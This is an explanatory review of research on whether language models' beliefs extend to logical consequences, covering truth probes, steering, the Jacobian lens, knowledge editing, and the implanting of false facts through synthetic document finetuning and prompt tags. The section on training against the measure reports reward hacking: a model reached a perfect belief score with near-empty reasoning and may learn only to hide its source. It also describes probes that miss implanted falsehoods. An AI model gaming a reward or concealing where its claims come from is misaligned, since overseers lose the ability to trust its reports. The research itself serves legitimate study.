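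In a test with articles on various topics, the prompt described only Alice's general position, not her opinion on each article. Nearly half of the CCS probes still learned what she would say about the articles on companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), this pattern arises because CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the final "Yes" or "No", and then picks up the next most prominent one, which need not be knowledge.

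Adding more logical constraints to the search would help up to a point. A researcher could require the probe to respect entailments as well as negations. If it marked "Vienna is in Austria" and "Austria has no sea coast" as true, it would also have to mark "Vienna is inland" as true. A random property such as the added word would soon break this rule, but the opinions of a consistent character would satisfy it. Ten logically independent claims have 1,024 (2¹⁰) consistent combinations of truth values, and each can be extended to a set of beliefs closed under entailment, so logic alone cannot identify the combination the model accepts. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

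Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts in which Anna believes that a cup is blue although it is red. Capable models say "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the world. Steele and colleagues argue that both kinds of question draw on the same "slot" for the colour, and that a separate mechanism selects whether to report the believed colour or the real one. They identified the slot using questions about a character's belief, then swapped its contents during questions about reality. According to the paper's project page, this moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped-in value in three models. So finding "blue" in the slot with a probe does not show whether the model takes the cup to be blue or only takes Anna to think so. If the same is true of other claims, a researcher who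 finds "Vienna is on the coast" in a model's activations must also find out whose view it is.

### Answers a model ranks first and never gives

Much stronger evidence that models encode more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They point out that a probe could do well at judging single claims just by detecting the model's uncertainty, since a model can encode that one answer is wrong without encoding which answer is right. They therefore measure how well a method of scoring ranks the possible answers to the same question:

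knowledge = (correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all correct-incorrect pairs).

In one question, Gekhman and colleagues asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the answers were ranked by how likely the model Gemma 2 9B was to write them, "BMW" came first and only three of the eight pairs were in the right order, for a score of 0.375. A probe on the model's activations put all eight pairs in the right order, for a score of 1.

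They compared the probe with three external scores, which use only the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs. Two are the probability that the model writes the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third is the probability that it writes "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every external score, they say the model has "hidden knowledge".

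The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer from a database if it was missing. They trained the linear probes on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, each with one right and one wrong answer.

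The probe beat the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, as between scores of 0.5 and 0.7, for example. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues attribute Llama's small gap to the third external score, which recovered much of what the probe found. This means Llama could often recognise an answer that it was unlikely to write.

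For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01. Luck probably doesn't explain this result. The 9% is about 16% of the questions with no correct sample, and a random ranking would do that well only if each had about five different wrong answers. A thousand samples on questions this hard probably produced many more.

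The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores used none. The probe might have learned what correct answers tend to look like, for instance that they name well-known companies. Training each probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions reduces this risk, as does keeping the test facts out of its training. Another check would be to train the same kind of probe on a model that had never learned the facts. If that probe ranked the answers nearly as well, the knowledge would have come from the probe's training.

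These results weaken the argument, based on output probabilities, that reversed facts leave no trace inside a model. In *Inside-Out*, a model could give a correct answer almost no chance of appearing in its output and still encode enough to rank it first. (Such an answer could still have been more probable than a random one, unlike the names in Berglund and colleagues' study, so the two findings are not exactly parallel.)

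The 9% figure is less relevant to the Vienna test because it concerns failures to recall an answer, whereas an evaluator who asks whether Vienna lies away from the sea has supplied the answer and wants only a yes or no. The third external score is the closest match, since it also asks the model to judge a proposed answer. It was the best of the three external scores in every comparison, so the 40% gap is the relevant figure for a mistaken "no". However, that gap concerns facts, not their consequences. Gekhman and colleagues left related facts out of their definition, such as whether a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. They also tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, because they had to sample and mark so many answers.

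### Who does the inferring, and what the model uses

When a probe marks a consequence as true, the inference may come from the probe's training rather than from the model. Suppose researchers train a linear probe on statements about which cities are inland. While the model reads "Vienna lies away from the sea", its activations almost certainly encode that Vienna is in Austria. The probe could learn from its training labels to classify cities in Austria, Switzerland and Hungary as inland. It would then mark the statement about Vienna as true even if the model had never connected Vienna with Austria's lack of a coast.

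A control task can expose this. The researchers give each country a random label, 1 or 0, and train the same kind of probe to predict the label from sentences about that country's cities. They then test it on cities left out of training. If it does nearly as well as the probe for inland cities, a probe of this kind can succeed by identifying the country and applying the label it learned for that country. The inland probe's success with Vienna would then not be evidence that the model had worked out the consequence. A good remedy is to train the truth probe on unrelated subjects, such as chemistry and sport, with no labelled claims about coasts. If it still classifies Vienna as inland, it must be detecting a general representation of truth that the model applies to the claim.

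Even then, the model may make no use of what the probe reads. A network's activations contain a great deal of information that has no effect on its answers, as a library may hold a book that nobody borrows. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see what happens. The simplest method, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model reads the claim:

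new h = h + α × w,

where a positive α moves the activations towards "true" and a negative α moves them towards "false". If the answers change accordingly, the direction has an effect on the model's behaviour.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) combines probing and steering in a test based on Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, the separate units that carry information from one part of a text to another. In large models, the probes distinguished true claims from false ones well, and steering along the directions they found reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Results were particularly good for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes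 such as belief according to some standard philosophical theories.

Coherence was the weakest result. It was "moderate" across models, as measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes to datasets they weren't trained on. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true. Calibration makes it reasonable to apply the uncertainty bound to the scores, so scores of 0.9 for each premise about Austria and 0.5 for the conclusion would be incoherent. But moderate coherence is hard to interpret because the faults could come from the model or from an imperfect probe, which will make even a perfectly coherent model look somewhat incoherent.

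Steering also needs a control, because moving the activations towards "true" might make a model say "yes" more often without changing its beliefs. To check, researchers could steer the model towards "Vienna lies away from the sea" and then ask whether Vienna is on a sea coast. The model would answer "no" if its belief about Vienna had changed, but "yes" if steering had only made it more likely to say "yes".

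How much these tests show about belief depends on what a state must do to count as a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method, which is to choose a candidate state, list the functions that beliefs typically have and check whether the state has them. Producing sincere affirmations is an obvious one, so a state that never leads the model to answer "yes" to a direct question would lack a very typical function of belief.

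### Representations that a model can put into words

A model may also use information that it cannot report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, looks for the difference between information a model can report and information it can only use. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no labels and estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the study for general readers with a comparison to the human brain, which does much of its work without our awareness.

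The method starts from the fact that a small change to the activations at one layer produces changes in the final layer, and so in the probability of every word. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how large these effects are. The researchers calculated it for many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average:

J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in activations at this layer).

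Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's last step, which turns final activations into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model say. Each word also has its own direction at that layer, so they can swap one word for another without changing the rest of the activation.

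One prompt began "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate word produced the answer that fit the new word 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at an earlier layer than swaps of the final answers. So the model had represented the intermediate step before it reached the answer, and had used that step to reach it.

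The same method could test whether Claude uses "Austria" when it answers the question about Vienna and the sea. If "Austria" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "Croatia" changed the answer, the model would have taken at least the first step of the inference. Replacing the word in the activations tests an immediate answer in the same way that editing "Austria" in the written reasoning tests a chain of thought.

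In another experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The information that made it write in Spanish was evidently separate from the information it used to name the language.

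In another experiment, a model continued a text with short lines and broke its own lines in about the right place. It must have kept track of their length, yet no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines. A model can therefore encode something and act on it without having it in a form it could report at that moment.

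A consequence could be hidden this way if information about Austria's borders guides what a model writes in a travel itinerary but never reaches the representations it uses to answer a direct question. The line-length case gives this idea only limited support. There, asking the model directly brought the information into a form it could report, and it answered correctly, whereas a model that denies that Vienna is inland gets the answer wrong even when asked directly.

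The study also suggests why written reasoning helps. When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on two-step questions but did about as well as before on tasks such as multiple-choice exams. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. Written working seems to partly replace these internal representations.

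The lens is seriously limited as a test for belief. It detects only concepts that a single token can name, and it returns a list of words without showing how they fit together, so it cannot identify the whole claims that Chalmers wants to find. A truth probe applies to whole claims, so combining it with the lens can show both whether the model represents a claim as true or false and whether the model used the premises.

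### Comparing the answer with the probe

None of the experiments above compares a model's answer with a probe's reading on a consequence of premises that the model affirms. An evaluator could make that comparison by running a cross-query test and keeping only the question sets in which the model affirms both premises and the probe classifies both as true. The evaluator would then record the model's answer and the probe's reading for the conclusion.

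| | Probe marks the consequence true | Probe does not mark it true |
|---|---|---|
| **Model affirms the consequence** | Answer and activations agree, and closure holds in both | The model may have guessed or leaned towards "yes", or the probe may have missed what it encodes |
| **Model denies the consequence** | The model encodes the consequence, and something else produced the "no" | The failure extends to the activations, or the probe may have missed what the model encodes |

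The lower two cells would separate possible explanations for a "no". If most denials fell in the left-hand cell, closure failures would mainly be failures of expression, and better elicitation might remove many of them. If most fell in the right-hand cell, the model would usually not have reached the conclusion. The evaluator should also run the probe on the opposite claim, that Vienna is on a sea coast. A high score for that claim would suggest that the model has stored a falsehood. Low or middling scores for both claims would suggest that it has no settled view.

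Probe errors could fill the left-hand cell on their own. Suppose a model denies the consequence in 150 sets and encodes it in none of them. A probe that wrongly marks 10% of unencoded claims as true would still put 15 sets in that cell. If the cell contained 40 sets, and the probe also recognised 90% of the claims that the model did encode, the true number x would satisfy

0.9x + 0.1(150 − x) = 40,

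which gives about 31. This correction assumes that the probe is as reliable on these claims as on the ones used to measure its errors. That is doubtful, because claims that confuse the model may confuse the probe too. The evaluator should therefore measure the errors on claims of the same form with known answers, including false ones such as "Lisbon lies away from the sea". A probe that marked Lisbon as inland too would be responding to the phrase.

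A reading of "true" would show that the model encodes the consequence while it considers the sentence "Vienna lies away from the sea", but not that it had a stored belief beforehand. The evaluator has to show the model the sentence to get the reading, and this may prompt the model to combine the two premises, just as a question prompts Joe to multiply twelve by thirteen.

The lower right-hand cell is unsurprising if beliefs are like stored sentences, but harder to explain if they are like maps. A defender of the map theory could reply that a linear probe is poorly suited to reading a map, because the activations might encode the positions of Vienna and the coasts without any single direction that marks the sentence about Vienna as true.

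A representationalist would take the lower left-hand cell as evidence of a belief that the model failed to express, provided that the model also uses the encoded claim. The evaluator could check this by steering the activations towards "false" while a user in Vienna asks for advice about a beach holiday. If the model then recommended a beach in Vienna instead of Trieste, that would show that the encoded claim had been guiding its advice. A dispositionalist could accept the same result as evidence of partial belief, because the model would have been disposed to act on the claim even while denying it. If steering changed nothing, the probe would have found information that the model encodes but does not use, and neither theorist would have much reason to call it a belief.

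## Whether consequences follow when a belief is implanted

An evaluator who asks about Vienna does not know which claims about the city the model learned in training. Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by implanting a fact, which means prompting, editing or training the model to treat a claim as true. They usually choose a false claim because the model is unlikely to have already learned it or its consequences.

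Suppose researchers train a model to treat Vienna as a seaport. If the trained model affirms that Austria has a sea coast and the original model denied it, the training caused the change. The researchers can also check whether the trained model affirms the implanted claim and whether its activations represent that claim as true.

But a false claim conflicts with other things the model has learned. If a model is taught that Vienna is a seaport, it could restore consistency by concluding either that Austria has a coast or that Vienna is in another country, such as Croatia. Either answer would show that it had drawn a consequence. Researchers therefore have to describe more of the altered world or accept more than one answer.

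### Ripple effects of small edits

Early work on implanting beliefs mostly checked whether a model repeated the new fact and kept unrelated facts unchanged. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that these checks were not enough. They used "ripple effects" to mean the other facts that must change when one fact changes. For example, if an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince, it must also make Prince a sibling of Carminowe.

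Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. One covers logical consequences such as the Carminowe example. Two combine the edited fact with another fact, for example by asking for the professions of Prince's siblings or for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Another uses a different name for the same person. The last two check that the edit has not damaged the model's knowledge of other facts, such as who Prince's mother is. Cohen and colleagues counted a question only if the edit had succeeded and the model had answered the question's original version correctly, much as a closure test counts only the sets in which the model affirms every premise.

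Three methods that change a model's weights directly had low average scores, between 38% and 66%. With these methods, GPT-2 got only 27% to 39% of the logical consequences right. In most failures, the model generated a wrong or irrelevant answer, or a statement that the answer was unknown, rather than its old answer.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. GPT-3 then averaged between 78% and 90% on the three parts of the benchmark, but only 31% to 69% on logical consequences. This was partly because GPT-3 often declined to answer, as it did on 49 of 100 logical questions that the researchers examined. Like other tests that supply a premise in the prompt, this one does not require the model to believe that premise.

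Later papers describe the same weakness. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as the number of intermediate steps grows, and *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical generalisation the most challenging category. But it is doubtful that these are closure failures. The editing methods change the link between one subject and one object, so they may have taught the model to complete a sentence without giving it a belief whose consequences it could affirm.

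### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how to tell whether a model believes an implanted fact or only repeats it. They call this "belief depth" and measure it in three ways: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact the way they represent genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts, at four levels of plausibility, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

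| Grade | Example of an implanted claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing, because the events came after its training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
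| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and likely implications. These descriptions can establish what follows from the fact, which was unclear in the example of Vienna as a seaport. If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for instance, the description can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length.

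The researchers compared three methods of implanting a belief. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they broke the description into single sentences and used AlphaEdit, a recent method, to change the weights for each. For synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

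### Using the fact

One implanted belief was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model would use this belief, Slocum and colleagues set tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about indirect effects, such as what heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs, without mentioning the baking temperature. Finally, they asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a chain of guesses. One example is a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

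Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response better fitted the real world or one in which the implanted fact was true. By this measure, the prompted models and the models trained on documents both used most of the implanted facts, but did less well on egregiously false ones. The directly edited models mostly failed to use the implanted facts. Some implanted facts affected answers on distant topics. For example, the inverse-cube law changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

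The scores can overstate how often responses reflect the implanted fact, because the researchers left out responses that the judge found ambiguous. If 40 of 100 responses fit the false world, 20 fit the true one and 40 are unclear, the score is 67%, although only 40% of the responses reflect the implanted fact. High scores on events after the knowledge cutoff are also weak evidence, because the original model scored high on them too. The real events were surprising, and the original model already rated the false versions, in which they had not happened, as likely.

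A model can also mention an implanted claim without inferring anything from it. In one set of transcripts, the implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers. The researchers asked each model to estimate the tuition revenue from American graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the invented effect but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the directly edited model, which did not use the claim. One transcript per method is too few to show whether the claim affected any of the estimates.

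Training on documents about a single subject makes such mentions more common. Without precautions, a model trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio might bring up the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this tendency by adding the ordinary web pages and putting a marker at the start of each document, but did not eliminate it.

Their most useful result for the study of closure came from keeping the total at 40,000 documents and varying the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as the other models, but they did much worse on the tests of consequences. A model can therefore reliably affirm an implanted fact but make little use of it.

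This has two possible explanations. Training on the fact in many settings may help a model connect it with what it already knows. Or more varied documents may state more of the consequences, since the descriptions they were based on included likely implications. In that case the model learned some of the consequences from the text, as in Deductive Closure Training, and did not have to infer them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. To do so, researchers would have to keep certain consequences out of every document and test only those.

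### Defending the fact

Prompted and document-trained models differed much more when Slocum and colleagues challenged them. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The implanted story was that it passed 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it really believed. The model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model replied that voters had defeated it.

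The same difference appeared when the researchers asked the models to find the falsehood in a text, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the implanted fact, while document-trained models kept all but some of the least plausible ones. One would expect this if a prompted model still has the original belief in its weights and the prompt only determines which claim it uses.

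Slocum and colleagues also compared a document-trained model with one told to pretend the fact was true. The pretending model did well on ordinary questions, but when a false answer would have caused real harm, it abandoned the subtle facts and the false versions of past events much more often than the document-trained model did. A dispositionalist would count this as good evidence that the document-trained model believes what it was taught, because they expect a believer to act on a claim when something depends on it.

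The researchers trained one model on a false inverse-cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force between them by eight, rather than by four as in the real law. The model used the false law when it solved physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it correctly called the law false.

A dispositionalist would say that this model partly believes the false law. A fragmentation theorist would say that it uses one body of information to solve problems and another to criticise texts. Researchers could test the fragmentation theory by asking the model to correct the text's worked examples, since the theory predicts that it would divide by four. If it called the law false but still divided by eight, it would probably be criticising the text only because it was asked for faults. The researchers should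 also ask it to criticise a text that states the correct law, since it might call that false too.

Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six false facts and asked it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The amount of reasoning had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. In ECF-Bench, by contrast, written reasoning reduced closure failures. It may be easier for a model to reason forwards from a claim than to reject the claim because of what it implies. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does not reward models for questioning their own beliefs.

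When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the trained models often replied that the matter was "nuanced" and continued to accept both the claim and the facts. Slocum and colleagues count this as robustness, and it is for someone who wants to implant a belief, but it is also a failure of consistency.

A detailed and accurate account from a simulated web search did make the trained models give up many of their false beliefs. But a false account from the same search persuaded the original model about as easily, even though it had learned the truth in training. The models seem to give great weight to any authoritative text they are shown, so their change of mind is weak evidence of how firmly they held the implanted belief.

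### Implanted facts under a probe

Slocum and colleagues then trained linear probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false claim as true and the corresponding true claim as false. Prompting and document training both did well on this test, except with the most egregious false claims.

So a model prompted with a false fact may use it and pass the probe, then abandon it as soon as someone challenges it. This may be because the probe detects what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which a prompt can change without changing the weights. This is another reason not to treat a probe reading of "true" as proof of a stored belief.

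In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted truths so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

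These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the facts implanted by training on documents that concerned events after the knowledge cutoff, and three of the five that concerned events before it. The probes found no linear difference between the facts they missed and genuine knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues warn that the model may not have disbelieved the facts that the probes caught, because a model can represent a claim distinctively for reasons unrelated to its truth. A person might likewise remember that a fact came from a sensational magazine and still believe it. When they broke one probe down into simpler features, some responded to false statements, some to hypothetical scenarios, and others to how normal or unsurprising a text was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected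 this difference in style.

A probe's failure to separate implanted claims from true ones doesn't show that the model believes them, either. A linear probe can miss a nonlinear difference, and a model could fail to distinguish a falsehood from a truth without using either. To find out whether a probe has detected disbelief, researchers could steer the model along the probe's direction. The direction would be related to belief if moving an implanted claim towards "false" made the model go back to recommending 350°F for cakes, but not if it only made the model's writing more excitable.

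### Treating any fact in the prompt as known

Document training needs a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a special prompt tag as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag and questioned the model.

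Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source anywhere, including the written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in that range added about 0.1. The same generator wrote both the training and test facts, which probably raised these rates. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

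The measure rose both because the model acted on the facts more often and because it cited the prompt less. But people also cite sources for things they believe, as when someone says they read in the paper that a bridge is closed and then takes another road. The measure may therefore undercount belief in the original model. Whether to count cases where the model cites the prompt matters even more for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, it acted on about 90% of the facts but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of its apparent belief is a matter of following the tag.

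Some of the questions come close to testing strict entailment. One tagged fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model assumed the year was 2023 and answered 28, as the two dates imply. Other questions were looser. For example, another tagged fact was that New York City is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada, and the model was asked for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital.

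The tag-trained model did almost as well on indirect implications and Fermi estimates as models each trained on one fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It held up less well when challenged. In a test with 80 facts, it still asserted the false claim after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model represented the facts as false. They counted how many of the Jacobian lens's top ten words at each layer meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The table shows the average count in the middle layers just after the model read the tag.

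| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |

The tag-trained model showed almost no sign of treating the false facts as false. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case fine-tuning had changed the activations so that the original lens could no longer read them, and got the same result.

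Even so, the absence of falsity words is weaker evidence of belief than a positive sign would be. The model may have learned not to assess claims in the tag. Training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3, so it may have weakened the model's response to falsehood in general. And the readout did not predict which facts the tag-trained model would defend. The correlation between a fact's count and how often the model kept the fact after two rebuttals was 0.03.

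Document training also had the side effect of making models more likely to treat invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as an invented mineral called orrenite were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.008, compared with 0.343 for models trained on documents about a single false fact and 0.116 for the tag-trained model. A model that accepts false claims more readily may affirm a consequence of its implanted fact without having inferred it. Researchers should therefore also ask about the consequences of false claims that they did not implant.

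### Training against the measure

The tag-trained model still sometimes cited "the provided facts" before using a tagged fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove this habit with reinforcement learning, which has a model try many responses and makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded responses that acted on the tagged fact without naming the tag or the prompt. The belief rate rose further, and on some tests it matched that of models trained on one fact each.

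But this reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so the training could have raised the score without strengthening the model's beliefs, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge. The model might have learned only to stop mentioning the tag.

Training that rewards a model for not mentioning the tag can make an answer that omits it much weaker evidence of belief. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to believe a tagged fact or to be only following the tag. Without that training, a believer would answer without mentioning the tag 80% of the time, and a follower 10% of the time. An answer that does not mention the tag then raises the probability of belief from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. If the training makes a believer omit the tag 95% of the time and a follower 80%, the same answer raises the probability only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 0.54.

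Sutradhar and Roger's failed attempts show that a model can exploit such a reward. With one setting, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the written reasoning became almost empty. In another attempt, the researchers found that 17% of the rewarded responses did not express genuine belief.

They reduced the problem by testing on kinds of question not used in training, and by using the Jacobian lens, which was not part of the reward. After the reinforcement learning, facts with more falsity words were somewhat less likely to survive two rebuttals (a correlation of −0.37), so here the readout carries some information about the model's later conduct. It would lose this value if developers also trained against it. The same applies to closure tests, because a developer who rewarded a model for passing them might get consistent answers without changing how the model draws consequences.

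### From implanted facts to ordinary beliefs

These experiments show that a claim learned in training can affect a model's answers to questions that never mention it. They also show that a model can use a claim, defend it or represent it as true without doing all three. There is no obvious reason why this should happen only with implanted claims. An evaluator who finds that a model affirms "Austria has no sea coast" should not assume that the model would use the claim when planning a journey, or keep it when a user objects.

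Other features of the experiments may not carry over to ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents on one subject, in which the implanted fact was usually central, whereas most ordinary facts appear in a model's training data in passing, among many others. The implanted facts were also false, so their consequences could conflict with what the model had already learned, which could make it less likely to affirm them. A true fact such as "Vienna is in Austria" fits everything else the model has learned about the city.

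Models also seem to accept implanted claims with little regard for the evidence. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and false. When asked, the models identified the documents as untrustworthy, but the notice weakened only the egregious beliefs. If ordinary training works the same way, that gives some support to Hofweber and colleagues' doubt about whether a model's internal states aim at truth. Training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true did not implant the belief. Slocum and colleagues think the model then learned the claim as part of a role.

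These experiments differ most from a closure test in that the consequences they test are likely but not logically necessary. Bakeries that use hotter ovens will probably spend more on maintenance, but they might buy sturdier ovens instead. A model that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F could therefore predict no extra cost without contradicting itself. The researchers also used another model to judge whether each response fitted a world where the implanted belief was true or one where it was false, so a low score may reflect a failed inference, a reasonable difference of opinion or a mistake by the judge.

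Researchers could combine the two approaches by implanting a premise with a strict consequence. They might invent a town called Lindmar, then train one copy of a model on varied documents that place it in Austria and another on matching documents that place it in Portugal. No document would mention the sea. They would then ask each copy, in separate conversations, where Lindmar is, whether that country has a coast, and whether Lindmar lies away from the sea. The last claim follows only if Lindmar is in Austria. If the first copy affirmed it in 90% of conversations and the second in 35%, the implanted premise would account for the 55-percentage-point difference. Because the town is invented, the premise would not conflict with anything the model had already learned, and no answer about Lindmar could have come from its original training.
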